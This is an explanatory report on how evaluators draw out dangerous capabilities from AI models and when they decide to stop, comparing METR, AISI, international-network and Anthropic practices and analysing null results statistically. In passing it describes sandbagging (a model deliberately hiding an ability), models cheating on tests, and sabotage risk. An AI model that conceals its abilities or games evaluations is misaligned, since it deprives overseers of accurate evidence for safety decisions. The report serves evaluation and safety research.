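# When to stop eliciting a capability from an AI model: stopping rules and the value of further testing

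## What does it mean to stop eliciting a capability?

Capability elicitation is the effort to get an AI model's best performance on a task. AI companies and outside evaluators do it before a model's release, especially for abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. They try better prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, and sometimes train it further on the task. If the model then does the dangerous task, they have found the capability. Often it does not, and at some point the evaluators stop trying and report a null result, meaning that they did not find the capability. Whether anyone should rely on that report depends a good deal on when and why they stopped.

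### How evaluators draw out a capability

The simplest technique is a better prompt, such as one that gets the model to plan or to split the task into parts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several more. Evaluators can give the model a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can have it produce many answers and keep the best. They can put it inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI likens the gains from such techniques to those from five to twenty times as much training computation.

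Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by training it more on the task of interest. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this as a separate route from prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply without the usual refusals. The helpful-only model is convenient because evaluators can use the same one for many capabilities, whereas they have to repeat fine-tuning for each.

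An attempt is one configuration of prompt, scaffold or training that the evaluators try and score. A campaign is one team's whole effort, from the start until it succeeds or gives up. The attempts in a campaign depend on one another, since the team builds each on what it learned from the last.

The choice of configuration can greatly affect a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from three companies with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, keeping the tasks and other conditions fixed. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

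Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an account of capability from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". On this view, elicitation means getting the model to try. A model that fails because a bug cut off its instructions may still have the capability, just as a pianist without a piano still has the ability to play.

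### Why the best performance counts

Ordinary benchmarks report averages, which are mostly the wrong numbers for a safety decision because people who want to misuse a model will not use it in the average way. In guidelines from the time of GPT-4, METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, gave three reasons for testing beyond the model as it stands. First, someone may steal the model, or its developer may publish it, and others can then fine-tune it. Second, even if it stays on the company's servers, a great many users will try many prompts and tools. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability behind them. Active elicitation makes such gaming harder.

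Best performance can mean the best that the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources, rather than the best that anyone could ever get. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among large AI developers, ties the necessary effort to this standard. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of a red team (people who play the attacker) with those of the attackers it stands in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outdoes all lone terrorists, but it does not outdo the whole open-source community.

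Comparing evaluators' efforts with those of terrorists doesn't help when the worry is the model's own conduct. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model with its own aims, acting without human direction, might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit. This could happen even if evaluators had searched more thoroughly than terrorists would.

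### One success and many failures

Barnett and Thiergart write that when a model completes a task, this "conclusively establishes" that it can, but a failure does not show where the model's ceiling is. In their example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times, so the 5% reflected the older setup rather than the model's limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI likewise regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

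The success has to be genuine. Models sometimes cheat on tests, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published results. A genuine success may still be hard to repeat. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a one-off success can show that something is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. A single lucky run would not quite meet Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success, but it still matters if an attacker can try a hundred times.

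Failures are harder to interpret because they have several causes. METR's guidelines call some failures spurious, such as when the agent program cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A small fix removes these failures, and the guidelines tell evaluators to make it before counting a failure. Other failures are "real", meaning that the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept and there is no obvious remedy. Trade-offs fall in between, where a fix for one task hurts performance on another. These categories are sensible, but METR said it had not confirmed by experiment that they behave as described.

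Even a careful evaluator can be unsure whether a failed test means that a model lacks a capability. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems, and the model did not complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, since it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections and never properly attempted the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model in training, so this was not quite the same model, and its success does not settle whether the earlier one could have done it.

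A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formally proves that a sufficiently capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so behaviour alone cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates. Eliciting harder does not help against this kind of concealment, though a more discerning evaluator can. The proof shows that such concealment is possible, but it is not evidence that any current model does it.

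### Ending a run, ending the repeats, ending the search

"Stopping" can refer to three decisions that evaluators make and people often conflate: when to cut off a single run, when to stop repeating runs of a fixed method, and when to stop searching for a better method.

A run ends when the model finishes or when it reaches a cap on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The cap alone can cause a failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual published budgets, and scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other areas. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a fixed cap may understate capability more with each generation. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network that would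 take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Larger budgets do not always help. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A reasonable check is whether the score is still rising at the cap. One METR researcher did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold, saw too little sign of a plateau at 8 million tokens, and repeated the measurement with 32 million (METR, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026).

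Models also vary from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat the same task with the same setup and must decide how many repeats are enough. Ordinary statistics works well for this decision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program, optstop, that stops sampling when the credible interval (the range in which the true score probably lies) is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate drops below 1%, because a test can be designed to find a single rare success. In AISI's trials, it reduced the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% while preserving the score estimates. But each score applies to only one setup, so repeating a task with a poor prompt doesn't show what the model could achieve with a better one.

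Suppose a team has set its caps generously and repeated its runs often enough, and the model still fails. The team must then decide whether to try another method, such as a new scaffold or fine-tuning on different data. This is the decision at issue when an evaluator reports finding no dangerous capability, and it is by far the hardest of the three. The untried methods are not a sample from any known population, and the next one may be a small variation on the last or an idea that nobody has had yet. Barnett and Thiergart see "no principled methods" for telling whether elicitation is as good as it could be. In its guidelines, METR asks the team to declare, at the end, that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. That declaration depends on the team's ideas as much as on the model, and other people may have better ideas later. *The Elicitation Game* notes that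 researchers have drawn hidden capabilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release".

Mistakes about caps and repeats also affect the search for better elicitation methods. Under a tight token cap, a good new scaffold can look no better than the old one, and the team drops it. With few repeats, a method that works one time in fifty usually looks like one that never works, because five runs have less than a one-in-ten chance of producing any successes. Even when both are set well, McFadyen and colleagues caution that a generous protocol may fail to show what the model could do if it used the same computation differently.

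### What one failed campaign does to the odds

None of this makes a null result worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against the view that safety tests tell us next to nothing, and computes what they do tell. The tool is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then one multiplication:

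odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is if the model has the capability with how probable it is if the model lacks it. For a failed search, Kaur writes this ratio as (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). For a capability, q₁ is the chance that the procedure succeeds when the capability is present, and q₀ is the chance that it appears to succeed when the capability is absent. If the evaluators check every apparent success and discard the false ones, q₀ is zero and the ratio becomes 1 − q, where q is the campaign's detection probability, the chance that it shows the capability if the model has it.

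Suppose evaluators estimate from similar models that a new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability, and their campaign has a detection probability of 0.6. If the campaign doesn't find the capability, the odds that the model has it drop from 1/9, or 0.111, to 0.111 × 0.4 = 0.044, which is a probability of about 4.3%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the capability, and the campaign would find it in 60 of them and miss it in 40. The campaign would also find nothing in the 900 models without the capability. That makes 940 null results, 40 of them from models that have the capability, and 40/940 is about 4.3%.

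How much a failed elicitation attempt lowers the chance that a model has a capability depends heavily on q, the probability that the attempt would detect the capability if it were present. If the chance was 10% before the attempt, a failure lowers it only to 9.1% when q is 0.1, but to about 0.6% when q is 0.95. A team cannot determine q from its own failure. Kaur points out that a high success rate is not a substitute for knowing q, because a procedure that registers "success" nine times in ten on safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence when it fails.

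At 4.3%, the developer still has to choose whether to release the model, release it with precautions such as monitoring or limits on who gets access, delay the release, or pay for more testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and when losses of that size are possible, 4.3% is not small. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lean towards further assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an extra test. But tests take money and time, and precautions burden every legitimate user. This report later returns to the same figures (10%, 0.6 and 4.3%) and takes those drawbacks into account.

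## How do evaluators decide to stop today?

A developer facing a 4.3% chance of a missed capability would want to know that the evaluators had a good reason to stop testing. Few evaluators have a written rule for when to stop, though METR published one in March 2024. Other institutes and companies have since written much more about how to search for capabilities than about when to stop searching.

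### METR's loop

The March 2024 guidelines divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. Evaluators may work on the development set as much as they like, changing prompts, tools and training to improve the model's performance. They keep the test set for the final score, so that they don't tune the model to particular tasks and mistake the result for general ability.

Before the search begins, METR asks the team to fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and to give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model needs a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If the model or scaffold has several versions, the team uses the one that scores highest.

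The team then runs the model on the development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them by cause into the spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs described earlier. The label determines how much work the team owes each failure:

- The team must fix every spurious failure. A failure counts as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a bad habit, which a little training should cure.
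- For a real failure, the team makes an honest attempt at a fix and may then leave it. A model that misjudges how many tokens an approach will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, falls under this heading.
- For a trade-off, the team can either remove the problem wherever it appears, or look for a reasonable general fix and accept what remains. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

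The team repeats this until it has fixed all the spurious failures and has either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types emerge once it fixes those.

Suppose a model fails 30 development tasks. In eight of them a bug cuts off the instructions, in seven the model refuses, in six its browser misreads a web page, in five it loses track of earlier information, and in four it reasons wrongly about cryptography. The team has to fix the bug and train away the refusals. It improves the browser, without writing special code for those six pages, and tries further training or better note-keeping for the memory and cryptography problems. The team can stop if the next round brings only more memory and cryptography failures, because it has addressed every major type of failure. It can also stop if the model gets further into its tasks and fails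 in a new way, such as by sticking with hopeless strategies for too long, because it has already dealt with the five most common types of failure.

METR's rule lets a team stop at that point even if it keeps uncovering new failures as it fixes old ones, which is some reason to think the model would go on improving. METR wanted to measure what a moderate effort could reach without making the evaluators carry out all of that effort. Evaluators are supposed to cover the rest with a safety margin, by adjusting the measured score upwards for gains that other people might make later. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the margin, and METR had only rough estimates of how large such gains are.

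Once the search is over, the team runs the test set. If a run fails for a spurious reason, the team can fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and continue from the same point, or count the run as a success. The last option may overstate what the model can do, but that is usually the safer error.

An outside reviewer can check much of this by reading the transcripts of the failed test runs and confirming that each comes with an explanation and an acceptable excuse: the failure is real or a trade-off, it never appeared on the development set, the team tried to fix it and could not, the fix did not carry over, or it remained after the team had dealt with the five biggest problems. This is probably the scheme's best feature, because the reviewer can judge whether the team followed the rule without deciding whether the model is dangerous. But the transcripts show only the methods the team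 used, so the reviewer has to think of any untried methods independently.

### What the closing declaration covers

When the team declares at the end that it knows of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, it is vouching only that no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. METR writes in a footnote that evaluators do not have to rule out the possibility that, if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. In a companion document, an example protocol for testing whether models can cause harm autonomously, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance on the test tasks.

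The word "predictably" limits the declaration to improvements that evaluators could foresee. If a scaffold has already helped three similar models, it will probably help a fourth, so a team that leaves it out has stopped too soon. The declaration does not cover a trick that nobody has thought of yet, even though one of the model's many users may find it after release.

METR suggested ways to check later whether a declaration had been right. A second team could try to beat the first team's score, or the evaluators could compare the model's later performance with what they had projected. METR also wanted evaluators to run the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and see whether the score looked reasonable. It planned to publish a target number for this check after a full trial. It also mentioned, but did not require, a tougher test on a password-locked model, which is trained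 to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. If the procedure works, the lock should not affect the final score.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It labelled the companion protocol version 0.1. The guidelines carry no notice that they have been replaced, and in July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes still directed evaluators to the companion protocol for advice on testing agents. The network's bibliography also lists a 2025 METR page of best practices for such tests. No published trial shows how often a team that follows the stopping rule misses a capability.

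The companion protocol contains a stricter rule for the narrower decision of when to stop repeating runs. Suppose a developer has promised to be 95% confident that a model lies below some threshold. The evaluators run every task once and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the score. If the interval includes the threshold, METR says they must either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval lies below it, with a statistical correction for having looked at the results along the way. Evaluators who stop early must therefore accept the more cautious conclusion, whereas METR's rule for ending the search for better methods has no such default.

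METR designed the protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month with a few million dollars. That is a reasonable amount of work to ask of an evaluator, but METR chose it because it was practical, and nothing suggests that a month is enough to find out what a model can do.

### Protocols that govern the search

AISI's Science of Evaluations team developed its 2025 protocol over two months so that the institute's groups would run elicitation experiments in the same way. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Researchers following the protocol's checklist set a proper baseline, choose their type of analysis in advance, run a pilot study, keep test data out of training, and report failed experiments as well as successful ones.

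AISI's summary of the protocol gives no condition for ending the search. The closest thing is its advice that researchers working on prompts and scaffolds find and fix "egregious failures" and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. New techniques appear every month, so it is hard to know when they have all been tried. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of the work as "evolving norms", which a working group maintains. AISI's optstop program ends only repeated runs of a fixed test.

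The requirement to report failed experiments helps readers interpret a null result. If a report documents 40 failed attempts and notes what each one changed, readers can form some view of how hard the team tried and what it overlooked, which they could only guess from the null result alone.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AISI's protocol and on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, so its advice is the closest thing to an international position. The paper covers tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions, and mostly leaves the testing of agents to other guidance.

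The network asks evaluators to split their test items into three sets. They explore with a handful of items, typically two to five, tune prompts and settings on 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score. The network calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one.

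All this guards against a score that is too high because the team tuned its method to the test. The network offers less help with a score that is too low because the team gave up early. It tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, and to alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones until they are "confident the evaluation is configured correctly". This is a stopping condition of a sort, but it concerns whether the test works. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and what a team short of resources should do first. The document's scope excludes the interpretation of results, including what a null result means.

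The network's glossary describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach and objectives before they collect data, as best practice for AI evaluations. A team could also preregister its rule for when to stop eliciting, though the network does not ask for this.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate, among other things, internal validity, external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Reproducibility alone does not protect against stopping too early, because a second team can reproduce a score that is too low.

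### Anthropic's changing standard

Companies set their own policies, and Anthropic's has become less specific over time. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, so that evaluations would flag a model well before it became dangerous. In October 2024 the company replaced these numbers with general requirements. Evaluators now had to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because specific methods can become outdated and the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

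A share of compute is a crude measure of effort, since a team can use the whole amount on bad prompts. But an outsider with access to the accounts can check whether the team used it. Checking whether a team has matched the effort of a hypothetical attacker is much harder.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out the adversary standard most fully. Researchers had to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Because attackers might steal the model or get round its safeguards, researchers had to test versions without safety training. They also had to consider what a moderately resourced group could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the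 model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Ideally, testing and the decision that followed would take about a month.

This gave evaluators an adversary to imitate and a minimum amount of work, but no way to tell when their effort matched the adversary's. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. In a footnote, the company anticipated a long period in which it could not show that a model was close to the threshold but could not rule out the risk either. Evaluators could then stop without claiming to have found nothing, because Anthropic would take the precautions anyway.

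Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no elicitation criterion. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. The policy still describes attackers. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for example, assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but the policy does not specify how hard evaluators should try to elicit help for such a team. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. In some cases outside reviewers then comment publicly on the assessment, and they could object that the company stopped too soon.

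In 2024 Anthropic had hoped for the opposite, saying that future versions of the policy might contain more precise and principled claims about what sufficient elicitation would look like. One obstacle it named was that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability from simply training the model to have it. OpenAI's description of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound reflects a similar uncertainty, and evaluators can't use it to determine when they have raised the bound far enough.

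| Guidance | Standard of effort | Whose efforts to match | When to end the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 guidelines | Fix all spurious failures; make an honest attempt at real ones | Another team using known methods | After addressing all major failure types, or the top five if new ones keep emerging |
| AISI, summary of 2025 protocol | Fix egregious failures; exhaust prompting techniques | Malicious actors of varying skill and resources | No condition |
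| International Network, 2026 | Enough for the purpose of the evaluation, weighed against cost | None specified | No condition |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | At least basic fine-tuning | Realistic attackers with moderate resources | No condition; ideally about a month for testing and decision |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significant effort" | Attackers described for some thresholds, but not as a standard for elicitation | No condition |

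### Three more months

Anthropic has also tried to estimate what its evaluators would find if they kept testing. In 2024, after testing Claude 3 Opus, its teams informally estimated the chance that the model would cross the company's warning lines after three more months of improvements in elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put it at roughly 30% for autonomous replication (surviving and spreading without human help), 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for those on cyberattacks.

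The teams did not say how far these chances overlapped. If the same improvements would push the model across several lines at once, the chance of crossing at least one could be as low as 30%. If the model could never cross more than one, it would be 65%. If the crossings were independent, it would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53%. On any of these assumptions, the evaluators stopped when they thought another three months had a substantial chance of changing the result.

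Anthropic made its warning lines, called "yellow lines", easier to reach than the "red lines" that marked real danger, so a model could cross a yellow line without being dangerous. A yellow-line test might, for instance, leave out one awkward step of a task. If a model crossed a yellow line, the company would have to pause until it had better safeguards, or until it had designed a harder test and shown that the model was still below the red line.

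A reader of the estimates asked what percentage Anthropic would treat as equivalent to having already crossed the line. An employee who had contributed to the estimates replied but didn't give a percentage. The employee thought it reasonable to continue more or less regardless of the estimate, because the yellow lines were a buffer and the red lines had a further buffer behind them. The 30% estimate was also less reliable than it looked, because it depended partly on warning lines that Anthropic had yet to write for the next round, and some forecasters may have had the existing lines in mind. And if a high forecast triggered a pause, forecasters would be under pressure to keep their forecasts low.

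The worry about pressure is serious. An honest estimate that triggers no response may be worth more than a distorted one that triggers one, and Anthropic could still use the estimates to decide where to do more research. But the rest of the reply relies on the buffers, which were weaker than they appeared. A review in October 2024 found that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026). If nobody knows how wide a buffer is, it can't justify ignoring a 30% chance of entering it.

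Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still required an informal forecast of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next round of comprehensive tests. It set no percentage at which a forecast would count as crossing a threshold.

### How campaigns have ended in practice

The October 2024 review also gives a rare example of a case where meeting a deadline would have meant stopping before the evaluators were satisfied. Anthropic's policy then required evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It judged that the delay improved the results, and sensibly extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

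The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers (best-of-N) or asking the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps systematically. Still, a team that had left out either technique could hardly have signed METR's declaration, since both were well known and had a good record of improving scores.

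In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its capability thresholds, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But it had noted in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (the reports that accompany the models' release) that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In that report it examined what could go wrong and what would prevent it, so that it was not relying solely on the finding that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

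Part of the subjective evidence came from a survey of Anthropic employees who had used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the survey and critiques the Risk Report that Anthropic published the same month. One question was whether Opus 4.6 had a less than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in L4", roughly an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding or tooling. This is close to what METR's declaration asks of evaluators, but adds a time limit and a probability. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report because one respondent had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%.

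## Does a run of attempts without improvement show that nothing is left to find?

A team will naturally want to stop trying new prompts and scaffolds once its best score stops rising. A patience rule formalizes this with two settings: a number of attempts, k, and the smallest improvement worth counting, d. The team records its best score so far and stops once k consecutive attempts have together raised it by less than d. If k is 5 and d is 2 percentage points, a team whose best score was 41% after attempt 15 and 42% after attempt 20 would stop after attempt 20.

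Such a rule is easy to set in advance, and an outsider can check it from a list of scores, whereas METR's rule about types of failure requires someone to read transcripts. But the rule makes sense only if a run of attempts without improvement is a sign that little remains to be found.

### Early stopping in neural networks

Patience rules are common in training neural networks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual version, in which training stops when the error on a validation set (examples held back from training) has not fallen by more than a small amount for some number of epochs (passes through the training data). Training for too long makes a network fit the quirks of its training examples, which raises its error on new examples.

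Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) compared 14 stopping criteria on 1,296 training runs covering 12 problems. One group, closely related to the patience rule, stopped training once the validation error had risen over several successive blocks of five epochs. The slower criteria gave about 4% lower error on new data than the faster ones, on average, but took about four times as long. The fastest criteria did as well as the best one in about 60% of runs, and the slowest did so in about 80%.

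The error curves were far from smooth. One had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began, with the lowest at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have saved most of the training time and raised validation error by only 1.1%. Prechelt found that the difference between the first and later minima was never huge.

Patience works in training because too much training eventually does harm, which the rule can detect, and because stopping at the wrong dip makes the result only slightly worse. Neither reason applies to elicitation. A thirtieth prompt cannot worsen the best result from the first 29, and an untried method may improve that result a lot. Changing the scaffold, for example, moved one model's accuracy on GAIA by 28 points.

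The rule can also miss the best result in network training. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared it with training to the end and then choosing the best version, on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. The rule could fall further short of the best result when it monitored a measure such as accuracy. A plausible reason is that accuracy changes in steps and can stay flat while the network improves. Elicitation scores have the same weakness. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that used to fail at step 3 of a ten-step attack and now fails at step 9 still scores zero.

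### The arithmetic of records

Suppose a team's attempts are independent draws from one continuous distribution of scores. This means that all the attempts come from the same pool of ideas, the team doesn't use what it learns from one attempt in the next, and no two scores are equal. Mathematicians who study records, such as record temperatures, have worked out what to expect in this case.

After n attempts, the best one is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, because nothing distinguishes one position from another. The last k attempts brought no new best exactly when the overall best lies among the first n − k. The chance of a drought of at least k attempts is therefore

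(n − k)/n

For n = 20 and k = 5, this is 15/20, or 75%. *Extremes and Records* (2019) uses the same symmetry to show that the nth draw is a new best with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution.

The same argument gives the chance that the next m attempts will bring a new best. They do so exactly when the best of all n + m attempts lies among the last m, which has probability

m/(n + m)

After 20 attempts, another five have a 5/25, or 20%, chance of beating the best score so far.

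A recent drought does not lower that 20%. Suppose we know the first n scores, but not their order, and the next m scores as well. We can then tell whether the next m include a new best by comparing the highest score in each group. Every order of the first n scores is still equally likely, so the chance that the last k of them set no new best is still (n − k)/n. A drought is therefore equally likely whether or not a new best is coming, so seeing one does not change the odds. This proof does not need full independence. It is enough that all orders of the scores are equally likely, as *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) notes for the 1/n result.

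The patience rule does worse still when a team applies it after every attempt, as it would in practice. New bests at different attempts are independent events in this model, so *Records in a changing world* treats them as a series of coin tosses in which a new best becomes less likely each time. Working through the tosses for k = 5 and d = 0 shows that the rule stops the team by attempt 9 in about 55% of campaigns, and by attempt 20 in about 99%. A larger d can only stop the team sooner. Yet improvement never ends in this model, and a team that stops at attempt 9 would have an even chance of beating its best score with nine more attempts.

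A run of attempts without improvement can still be evidence about whether the independent-draws model is right. Suppose the alternative is that the team had already exhausted its possibilities before the run began, which would make the run certain. Under independent draws, the probability that the last k of n attempts bring no improvement is (n − k)/n, so the likelihood ratio in favour of exhaustion is n/(n − k). If the last five of 20 attempts bring no improvement, the ratio is 1.33, which raises the probability of exhaustion from 50% to 57%. If the best score came at attempt 2 and the next 18 brought no improvement, the ratio is 10, and 50% becomes 91%. The strength of the evidence depends on the run's share of all attempts, which a stopping rule with a fixed k ignores.

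The formula offers evaluators some reassurance, but this comes from the number of attempts rather than from the run without improvement. If all n attempts so far have scored below a danger line, crossing it requires a new best score, so the chance that any of the next m attempts will cross it is at most m/(n + m). After 100 attempts below the line, five more of the same kind have less than a 5% chance of crossing it. But users of a released model may make 10,000 more attempts, which raises the bound to 99%, too high to be reassuring.

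### When a drought is informative

Real elicitation campaigns violate the assumption that attempts are independent draws from one pool. Teams tend to try their most promising ideas first, which makes later improvements less likely than the formula implies, but they also learn as they go, which makes later improvements more likely. Whether a run of attempts without improvement is informative depends on how the attempts relate to one another and to what is left to find.

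A team may have a finite number of ideas to try. If it has 30 and tries them in random order, then after 20 the chance that the best is still to come is 10/30, whether or not the recent attempts brought any improvement. A run without improvement is informative only when nobody knows how many ideas there are, because a team that is running out starts to repeat itself, and a repeat cannot set a new best. The repetition is better evidence than the flat score. Software testers use the rate at which tests turn up something new in much the same way.

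A ceiling on the score makes later improvements small, though not necessarily rare. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 20 attempts averages 95.2 and the best of 25 averages 96.2. The extra five attempts have a 20% chance of producing a new best, but the average gain is less than a point. If a measure instead has no upper limit, and scores above any level become half as common each time the level doubles, half of all new bests at least double the old one. Runs without improvement are equally common in both cases, so a team needs other evidence that a ceiling exists. On a test where the model already solves 98% of tasks, the ceiling is obvious. When the score is low, the only ceiling that could explain the plateau is the model's own ability, which is what the team is trying to measure.

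A run of attempts without improvement is most informative when attempts build on each other. Suppose each attempt makes a random change to the previous one, equally likely to help or hurt, and the team keeps the change either way. The score then follows a random walk. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) reports that the chance of a new best immediately following another is 1/2. The standard formula for such walks gives about a 75% chance of a new best within five attempts of the last one. If none of those five sets a new best, the chance that one of the next five will is only about 28%, because the score has probably drifted well below its peak.

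A sensible team goes back to its best version and varies that. If many small changes to a scaffold have failed to help, more small changes probably won't help much, but the team has learned little about scaffolds with a different design.

Research on a related problem suggests that it is hard to tell from a flat curve how much improvement is left. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods can predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. It then applied the approach to AI agents doing research, whose successive attempts to improve a result are much like an elicitation campaign. For a single agent run, no forecast beat the assumption that the score would stay where it was. When the forecasters used several runs on each task together, they could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still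 to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect ranking). This is a reason to run several separate campaigns, although a ranking of tasks doesn't show how much improvement remains on a particular one.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed by a code change that took effect only after the first fifth of training. The run that was ahead at that point finished ahead in 46% of pairs. Two language models that had read a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs correctly. The change had not yet affected the training curves, so only the description contained information about it.

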